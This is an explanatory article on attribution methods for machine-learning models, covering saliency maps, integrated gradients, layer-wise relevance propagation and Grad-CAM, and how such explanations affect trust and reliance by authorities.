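# Attribution methods and the trust of authorities in model predictions

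## What an attribution score claims

An attribution method gives each input to a machine-learning model a number meant to measure how much that input contributed to a particular prediction. These methods are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model. They can also show them to people who act on its predictions, such as a doctor, who might see which part of a scan led the model to suggest a diagnosis.

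A model here is a function that takes a list of inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns an output F(x), often a probability between 0 and 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to some reference input. A feature is whatever receives one of these numbers, such as a pixel, a region of an image, a word, or a column in a table. When the features are parts of an image, software usually draws the numbers over the image as a heatmap, called a saliency map. In the colour scheme described in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it.

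The definition is exact about everything except the word "contribution", and a good deal of the trouble with attribution scores starts there.

### Basic terms

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) matches local explanations to the user's question "What did it just do?" and global explanations to "How does it work?" An attribution is local, so a bank that learns why its model turned down one applicant still knows rather little about how the model will treat the next thousand.

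Attributions are usually post hoc as well, meaning they are computed after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. A short decision tree doesn't need them, because a person can trace its path from inputs to output, which nobody can do for a neural network with millions of parameters. One way around this is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, and read the scores off the surrogate.

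A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge heatmaps by eye will favour those that match their expectations, and may rate a more faithful method lower. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, the method may be bad, or the model may really use the background.

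The gradient of a model at an input is a list of rates, one per feature. Each rate measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the rates are the coefficients, which are the same for every input. In a neural network, they vary from input to input and fall to zero wherever the output has levelled off.

A baseline is the reference input that stands for features being absent. It is needed because a model requires a number in every slot, so a pixel can be replaced but not deleted. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing out that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For object recognition they use a black image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation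 Differences*, fill each position with the background frequencies of the four letters. Their rule of thumb is to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The person explaining the prediction chooses the answer, and a different answer can give different scores for the same prediction.

One more term matters for images. Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to some local pattern, such as an edge, and the network stores the responses in a grid called a feature map. Later layers run new filters over the earlier maps, so their maps respond to larger and more complicated patterns but locate them less precisely. (The "feature" in a feature map is a pattern inside the network. It is not a feature in the sense of an input that receives a score.)

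### Three meanings of "contribution"

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of contribution. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists five notions from well-known methods for images: sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values and filter activations. Some of these are closer relatives than their names suggest, but "how much did this input contribute?" can mean at least three different things:

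- **Small change.** If the input moved slightly, how fast would the output move?
- **Removal.** If the baseline value replaced the input, how much would the output change?
- **Share.** If the prediction is a total to divide among the inputs, like a bill among diners, how much should each one get?

People who ask for shares usually want them to add up. Attribution scores satisfy completeness if they sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline x′, or a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums, and less pressing when they only want the top label.

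Ancona and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. On the small-change reading, the scores are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment matters about ten times as much. On the removal reading, with a baseline of zero, the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, so the ranking flips. Both answers are correct, and the investor can use the small-change scores to decide where to put the next dollar and the removal scores to see where the $115,000 came from. Someone who sees only a bar chart headed "importance" can't tell which kind of score it shows.

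In that example, the effect of removing an investment equals its share of the total, since $105,000 and $10,000 add up to that total. The amounts add up because the model is a sum in which each investment earns its return regardless of the other. When inputs interact, the effect of removing an input can differ from its share.

Consider a flood alarm with two sensors on the same stretch of river. Each sensor reports a number from 0 (normal) to 1 (flood), and the alarm computes

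f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

The alarm sounds at full strength when the output reaches 1, and either sensor alone can raise it to 1. Tonight both sensors read 1. The baseline is (0, 0), an ordinary dry evening when the output is 0. How much did each sensor contribute?

The output has risen from 0 to 1, and the sensors are the only inputs, so together they should account for the whole rise. But the alarm would have sounded even if only one of them had fired. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behaviour to criticise rival methods, and the main methods assign different scores to its inputs. An engineer who sees a low score for a sensor might conclude that the sensor is useless and remove it, when the low score meant only that the other sensor would have been enough to set off the alarm that night.

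### Trust, reliance and authorities

Judging whether an attribution is good is partly a mathematical problem, but studying whether it changes what people do is a psychological one, which requires equally careful use of terms.

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows the model's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites two experiments from 2019 to show how studies confuse these concepts. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that heatmaps increased "trust", measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the model's output. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested different explanations of a university-admissions algorithm and found no effect on "trust", measured with a survey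 scale. These results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured trust.

More trust is not always better, so many researchers aim at appropriate trust, which means trusting a model when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers and finds overlapping terms, including calibrated, warranted and justified trust. It proposes that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, with over-trust above that point and under-trust below it. Someone who correctly believes that a model is right three times in four meets this definition but may still not know which predictions are wrong. Judging individual predictions is harder, and a local explanation ought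 to help with it.

The same idea applied to behaviour is appropriate reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a person decides first, then sees the model's advice, then decides again. When exactly one of the two was right at the start, there are four possible outcomes:

| Start | Person keeps own decision | Person switches to the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
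| Person wrong, model right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The entries in this table cannot come from a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly, and they argue that trust scores cannot replace such measurements. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, and only two tested people with experience of the domain or of AI.

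That gap matters for authorities, the public bodies and officials that act on a model's output or that approve or supervise its use. Some officials, such as a police officer looking at a risk score or a forecaster looking at a predicted storm track, decide about one output at a time, often quickly. Bodies such as financial supervisors and aviation certifiers may never look at an individual prediction, and have to judge whether a model will behave acceptably over all the cases it will handle. An attribution is local, so it fits the officer's problem much more obviously than the certifier's.

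*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The decision makers then want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and whether the data sources remain reliable in all operating conditions. They can't answer either question from a ranking of features. Both questions matter for what one could call operational trust, an authority's readiness to let a model's output guide its routine decisions.

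### The argument from explanation to use

The usual argument for showing attributions to authorities is that explanations help people understand a model, understanding it leads them to trust it, and trusting it leads them to use it. A version of this argument shaped the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, 2025). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the programme's conceptual model, in which explanations improve the user's mental model (their knowledge about the system) and performance, and these in turn produce appropriate trust. Hoffman and colleagues introduce much the same chain with the words "by hypothesis", but later writers have often been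 less careful. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them assume explainability will "build trust", and that the evidence about when it does is unclear.

The argument has three links, and each needs evidence of its own.

To understand a prediction from its explanation, the reader needs a faithful explanation and must know which question the scores answer. An investor who reads a small-change score as a share of the total will be confident but mistaken. Asking people whether they feel they understand therefore doesn't establish whether they do. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction with an explanation and the user's actual mental model as separate things to measure. *Who to Trust, How and Why* reports that the ethics papers rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

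*From understanding to trust.* Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a positive correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The result is statistically solid, but it corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. It also combines two links, from explanation to understanding and from understanding to trust, so it cannot show which of them is weak. A low correlation isn't necessarily bad, because someone who comes to understand a poor model ought to trust it less. An explanation that raised trust in every model would mislead a certifier about the poor ones.

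Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter, as Scharowski and colleagues point out. They cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the experimental literature, reports several studies in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, which seems especially likely for officials whose employer has already bought it.

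Even where people do use a model's advice more, they may follow it whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 240 people who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested separately. This breakdown is not an attribution score, but it similarly shows something of what is behind a prediction. The system's accuracy was fixed at 75 percent whether the two sources agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants who saw the sources agree still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the sources disagree did not change participants' decisions.

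## Gradient methods: saliency maps and integrated gradients

The oldest attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient. Gradients take little compute to obtain, and training already depends on them. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the network's output and works back through the layers, multiplying rates of change. In training, it computes the rate at which the error changes with each of the network's weights. Gradient methods use the same algorithm to compute the rate at which the output changes with each input, and build on those rates. This requires access to the inside of the model, so an authority that can only send queries to a vendor's closed system can't use these methods.

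### The plain saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the saliency map for convolutional networks. The recipe has four steps:

1. Pick a class, such as "dog", and take the network's score S for that class.
2. Differentiate S with respect to every pixel value in the image. One backward pass is enough.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives (red, green and blue), so keep the largest.
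4. Draw the results as a heatmap.

The score in step 1 is the number the network computes before softmax, a final operation that turns all the class scores into probabilities. A map of the probability of "dog" would mix evidence for dogs with evidence against cats, because that probability can also rise when the score for "cat" falls.

The justification for step 2 is that a smooth function is almost linear near any given point. Near the image I₀, the score is approximately S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the list of derivatives at I₀. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel can change the score, so Simonyan and colleagues take a large value in w to mark a pixel where a small change has a large effect. This is "contribution" only in the small-change sense. A bright spot on the dog's ear means that slightly lightening or darkening the ear would change the "dog"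 score quickly, not that the score came from the ear.

Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the effect, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that it gives clearer maps for photographs. They suggest that the sign in photographs depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. For handwritten digits, always white on black in the standard dataset, the sign is informative. They also cap extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These choices can produce rather different heatmaps from the same gradient.

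Some evidence suggests that the maps highlight relevant parts of an image. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, although their network was trained only on image labels, not object locations. But a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a separate program that groups pixels by colour to fill in the rest.

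### Saturation and noise

Suppose a flood alarm outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the readings from two sensors, and both sensors read 1. Lowering either reading to 0.99 reduces the sum from 2 to 1.99, so the output stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the saliency map is blank even though the alarm is sounding at full strength.

This fault is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU, the most common nonlinear part of a neural network, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Plain gradients therefore fail a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature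 must get a nonzero score. In a large network, saturation may hide some important features and leave others visible, which is harder to notice than an empty map.

The other fault is noise. Saliency maps of photographs tend to have bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network might really use those pixels, but they favor the explanation that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually altered an image by so little that the first and last versions looked identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal.

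Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a one-layer model F(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. Between two nearby inputs x and z, the saliency scores can change by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖z − x‖.

The term H″ measures how sharply the function bends, so the bound is tight where the function is nearly straight. This suggests changing the network instead of the map, for example by adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, raising their Gini index, a measure of concentration, from 0.49 to 0.68. But accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 percent. The maps also became less stable relative to the network's output, and smoothing the internal feature maps only partly fixed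 this. An authority that asked for cleaner heatmaps produced this way would get a different and less accurate model.

### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this estimates how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of removing a feature, rather than of changing it slightly. For the investor's two holdings, it matches the removal scores exactly because that model is linear.

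The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero, and in the flood alarm it doesn't. The score is 1 × 0 = 0 for each sensor. Shrikumar and colleagues saw something similar in a network they had trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, but their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a reference input.

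Multiplying by the input creates a further problem for images. If black is coded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Smilkov and colleagues, who give this example, also warn that the multiplied maps may look sharp partly because the photograph is sharp.

SmoothGrad, their own proposal, goes after the noise. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a saliency map M for each noisy copy, and averages them:

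SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)].

They recommend a noise level of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. After inspecting 200 images by eye, they judged the results more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Later measurements support this judgement, at least for location. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports scores of 0.556 for plain gradients and 0.789 for SmoothGrad in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point of a map falls on the object.

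SmoothGrad does very little to correct saturation. In the flood alarm, with noise of 0.2 on each sensor, the sum of the readings drops below 1 in only about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the average gradient is still practically 0. Half of the noisy readings also exceed 1, which no real sensor reports. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports the same problem in images, where some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. It estimates that these values add up to 12.62 percent additional noise.

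In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) changed the backward pass to show which patterns excite a neuron deep inside a network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that was off when the network processed the image. Their method, guided backpropagation, also blocks any negative signal arriving from the layer above, so only paths that raise the neuron's activity survive. The resulting images are very crisp, but as Springenberg and colleagues note, they are no longer gradients. It is hard to say what their values measure.

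The flood alarm shows why this matters. An engineer could build it from ReLUs in at least two ways:

- **Network A:** 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- **Network B:** ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Networks A and B produce the same output for every possible sensor reading. With both sensors at 1, guided backpropagation gives each sensor a score of 0 on network A, where the only ReLU is off. On network B it gives each sensor a score of 1, because it keeps the positive signal through the left-hand ReLU and discards the negative signal that should have cancelled it. The scores therefore depend on the wiring, which is irrelevant to the person who hears the alarm. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same image. Sharpness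 is a poor guide to faithfulness. One way to test faithfulness is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that satisfied sensitivity and also gave identical scores for networks that compute the same function, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Plain gradients meet the second requirement, since a derivative depends only on the function. But they can fail sensitivity because they are computed only at the input, where the function may be flat. Integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along the whole path from the baseline x′ to the input x.

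The journey follows a straight line. At a fraction α of the way along, the input is x′ + α(x − x′), so all the features move together from their baseline values to their actual values. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In words, it is the distance the feature travels times its average gradient on the way.

For the flood alarm with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α), where the alarm computes min(1, 2α). Each sensor's gradient is 1 until α reaches 1/2, then 0 because the output stays at 1. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the change in each sensor's reading, 1, gives each sensor a score of 1/2. The scores add up to 1, the total rise in the output.

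They always add up, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way, so that g(0) is the prediction at the baseline and g(1) is the prediction to explain. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's rate of change gives its total change:

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

By the chain rule, the rate of change along the path is the sum of the effects of all the features:

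g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating that sum term by term gives one IGᵢ for each feature, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness. It holds even if F has kinks, like those in a ReLU, as long as the path crosses the kinks rather than running along them. Sensitivity follows from completeness, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score equals the entire change in F.

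A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 5, the flood alarm's gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each sensor gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, each gets 0.48. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the formula becomes gradient times input, and the scores are 0 again. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. This check catches arithmetic errors, but it can't show that the right features received the credit, because any division of the same total would pass.

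Some of the better evidence for integrated gradients comes from debugging. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the method showed that the word "charles" pushed the model towards expecting a yes or no. In a chemistry model, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This looked wrong, so Sundararajan and colleagues examined the network and found that its design did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. A developer can treat an attribution as a lead and check it against the network in this way, but an official with a heatmap and little time usually can't.

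### Choosing the baseline and the path

With the baseline (0, 1), which represents an evening when the second sensor had already fired, both sensors score 0 for the same alarm. The second sensor's reading doesn't change, and the first sensor's reading rises from 0 to 1 while the output stays at 1. Completeness still holds because the scores sum to 0, which is the change in output. With the baseline (0, 0.5), which represents a damp evening at the second sensor, the first sensor scores 1/3 and the second scores 1/6.

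These answers are all valid because they address different questions. With the baseline (0, 0), the question is why the alarm is sounding tonight when it is silent on a dry evening, and with (0, 1), it is what changed since the second sensor went off. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage of the method, because an explicit baseline makes the question clear. The advantage is lost if the software picks a default baseline without showing it to the user.

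Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for integrated gradients that contains no signal and gives a prediction near zero. For images they use a black baseline. Black pixels don't differ from it, so the pixels of a black ball score 0 even if the model relies on them to recognize the ball. For text they replace each word with a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Choosing a baseline is harder for weather and climate models. A natural choice is the average state of the system, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that this state may never occur. Even when the baseline and the input are both real states, the straight path between them can pass through conditions that make no physical sense. The training data contains nothing like these conditions, so the model's gradients there may be meaningless, yet integrated gradients includes them in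 the attribution. A forecaster could not detect this from the finished map.

One response is to average the scores over many baselines, a method known as expected gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that this reduces the bias from any one baseline but requires many extra passes through the network. It proposes sampling baselines along the path, which needs less computation. Averaging also makes the scores harder to interpret. For the flood alarm, the average over (0, 0) and (0, 1) is 1/4 for each sensor, and it would be hard to explain to an engineer what 1/4 means.

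The path is also a choice. If the first sensor rises to 1 before the second one moves, the first gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. Every path method satisfies completeness, so completeness can't determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, and they claimed it was the only path that does. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) addresses this problem with four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

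Researchers have nevertheless tried other paths, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several. Guided integrated gradients moves the features with small gradients first, to avoid the regions that contribute the most noise. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Spectral integrated gradients adds the image's large structures before its details. The straight line is still the most widely used path, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods.

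### Attribution for transformers

Researchers developed many of these methods on convolutional networks, but today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes weights between tokens and uses them to mix the tokens' contents. Gradient methods score every number in a token's list, and software usually combines these scores into one per token.

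Plain gradients work badly for transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces this to the attention operation and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes another difficulty with models that write text one token at a time, since each new token needs its own attribution and the noise can accumulate.

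Much of the recent work has turned to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its activity, so the total ideally stays the same from layer to layer. If input i adds zᵢⱼ to neuron j, then

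Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, this basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input if it includes the bias terms. The newer versions differ from it mainly in their special rules for transformer components.

Attention multiplies weights by contents, and LRP rules differ in how they split the credit for a product. CP-LRP, from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the contents. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half to each. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show a flaw in the equal split, which is that the credit depends on the order of multiplication. The three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed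 as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8 in both cases.

On a real model, however, integrated gradients did far worse. You et al. tested the methods on BERT, a transformer they had trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, using short excerpts (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). They compared each token's score with the effect of removing only that token (leave-one-out). They also deleted tokens in order of score. The deletion gap in the table measures how much better the prediction holds up when the lowest-scoring tokens are deleted first than when the highest-scoring ones are.

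| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

The low correlations alone aren't enough to reject integrated gradients. Leave-one-out gives both flood sensors 0 because either one is enough, and a method that gives them 1/2 each is measuring something different. Long reviews probably contain similar repetition, which may be why leave-one-out has a smaller deletion gap than either form of LRP on IMDB. But the deletion gap for integrated gradients on IMDB is negative, meaning that the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest, even though all its mathematical guarantees held. *The Neglected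 Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that some of the problems with such methods on transformers come from how people adapt them, and that three explanation methods built on integrated gradients contain significant errors.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the positional encoding, which tracks word order. Relevance that should have gone to a token's position was lost, so the totals no longer matched. They added rules for positional encoding and tested the result on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by masking tokens in order of their scores. One measure of error was 14.5 percent lower than with AttnLRP. On the newer Llama 3, the same measure improved by about 7.7 percent for multiple-choice questions but only about 3 percent for predicting the next word. Scores based on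 position alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests, which suggests that the older maps had left out a good deal.

LRP used to need new code for each type of network, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a general version that handled 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), LRP was the most faithful of the methods tested on models of gene activity in cells.

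Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to study why language models make mistakes. They located the first wrong token in a failed answer, found a replacement that would have corrected the answer, and attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the words of the prompt. Attributing the difference helps explain why the model wrote one word instead of another, which is easier to interpret than why it wrote that word at all. The attributions gave useful clues in some cases and not in others. The method could not be applied to most failures, because it needs a clear first error and a single replacement that repairs the answer. They found such a pair in 41 percent of the failures on mathematics problems, about 20 percent of those in coding and in following instructions, and 17 percent of those on long tasks in which the model acted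 as an agent.

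## Grad-CAM: heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer

Gradient saliency and integrated gradients score single pixels, and their maps of photographs often look speckled. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead scores the cells of a coarse grid deep inside a convolutional network, where filters respond to patterns such as fur or wheels, and then enlarges the grid to cover the photograph. Grad-CAM, its best-known extension, does the same for networks that CAM can't handle.

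### Class activation mapping

Many image networks pass their last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. This makes it hard to tell which part of the image a class score came from. The network in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) instead averages each feature map over all its cells (global average pooling) and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages.

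Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and wₖ the weight of that map for the class "dog". Apart from a constant factor, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖ × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)].

The second form sums the same terms, but groups them by location. The CAM value of a cell is the part in brackets, M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j). These values add up to the class score across all cells, so each one is its cell's contribution to the score.

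The maps located objects well for a network that had not been trained on object locations. On a task from a 2014 competition, Zhou and colleagues reached an error rate of 37.1 percent, against 34.2 percent for an older network that had been trained on locations and 46.4 percent for plain saliency maps. But they first had to remove the final layers of three well-known networks, add the pooling step and retrain on 1.3 million images, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting map explains the rebuilt network, so someone who wants to understand a model already in service would have to replace it first.

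### The Grad-CAM algorithm

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by computing the weights from gradients. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network. Keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the class score y, before softmax.
2. Differentiate y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over each map, which gives one weight per map.
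4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Replace negative values with 0, using a ReLU.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and draw it as a heatmap.

With Z cells in each map, steps 2 and 3 give the weights

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j),

and steps 4 and 5 give the map

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

In a network that ends like Zhou's, every cell of map k has the same derivative, wₖ/Z, so the average is also wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM then produces the CAM map, scaled by a constant and with negative values removed. In other networks the derivatives differ from cell to cell, and nothing in the architecture justifies averaging them. But averaging lets Grad-CAM work for any output with a gradient, without retraining the network, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture.

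Take a layer with two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid, and write each map row by row. The first map has found its pattern at the top left, A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0], and the second at the bottom right, A₂ = [0, 0; 0, 2]. For the class "dog" their weights are 0.5 and −1, so the first pattern counts for a dog and the second against. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [4, 0; 0, 0] − 1 × [0, 0; 0, 2] = [2, 0; 0, −2].

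The ReLU turns the map into [2, 0; 0, 0], which removes the evidence against the class. A viewer sees one warm corner and can't tell whether the opposite corner was irrelevant or counted against "dog" as strongly as the warm corner counted for it. Software also usually rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it, so a class with weak support can get as bright a heatmap as one with strong support.

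Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the image. In their tests, keeping them raised the error in locating objects from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. That is a good reason to drop them when finding the dog, but a weaker one when explaining the score. They also propose reversing the sign of the gradients to show only the evidence against the class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes [0, 0; 0, 2]. An official deciding whether to act on a prediction would want to see both maps.

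The most persuasive use of Grad-CAM in the original paper is debugging. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, but it classified only 82 percent of new images correctly. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. They checked the training pictures and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

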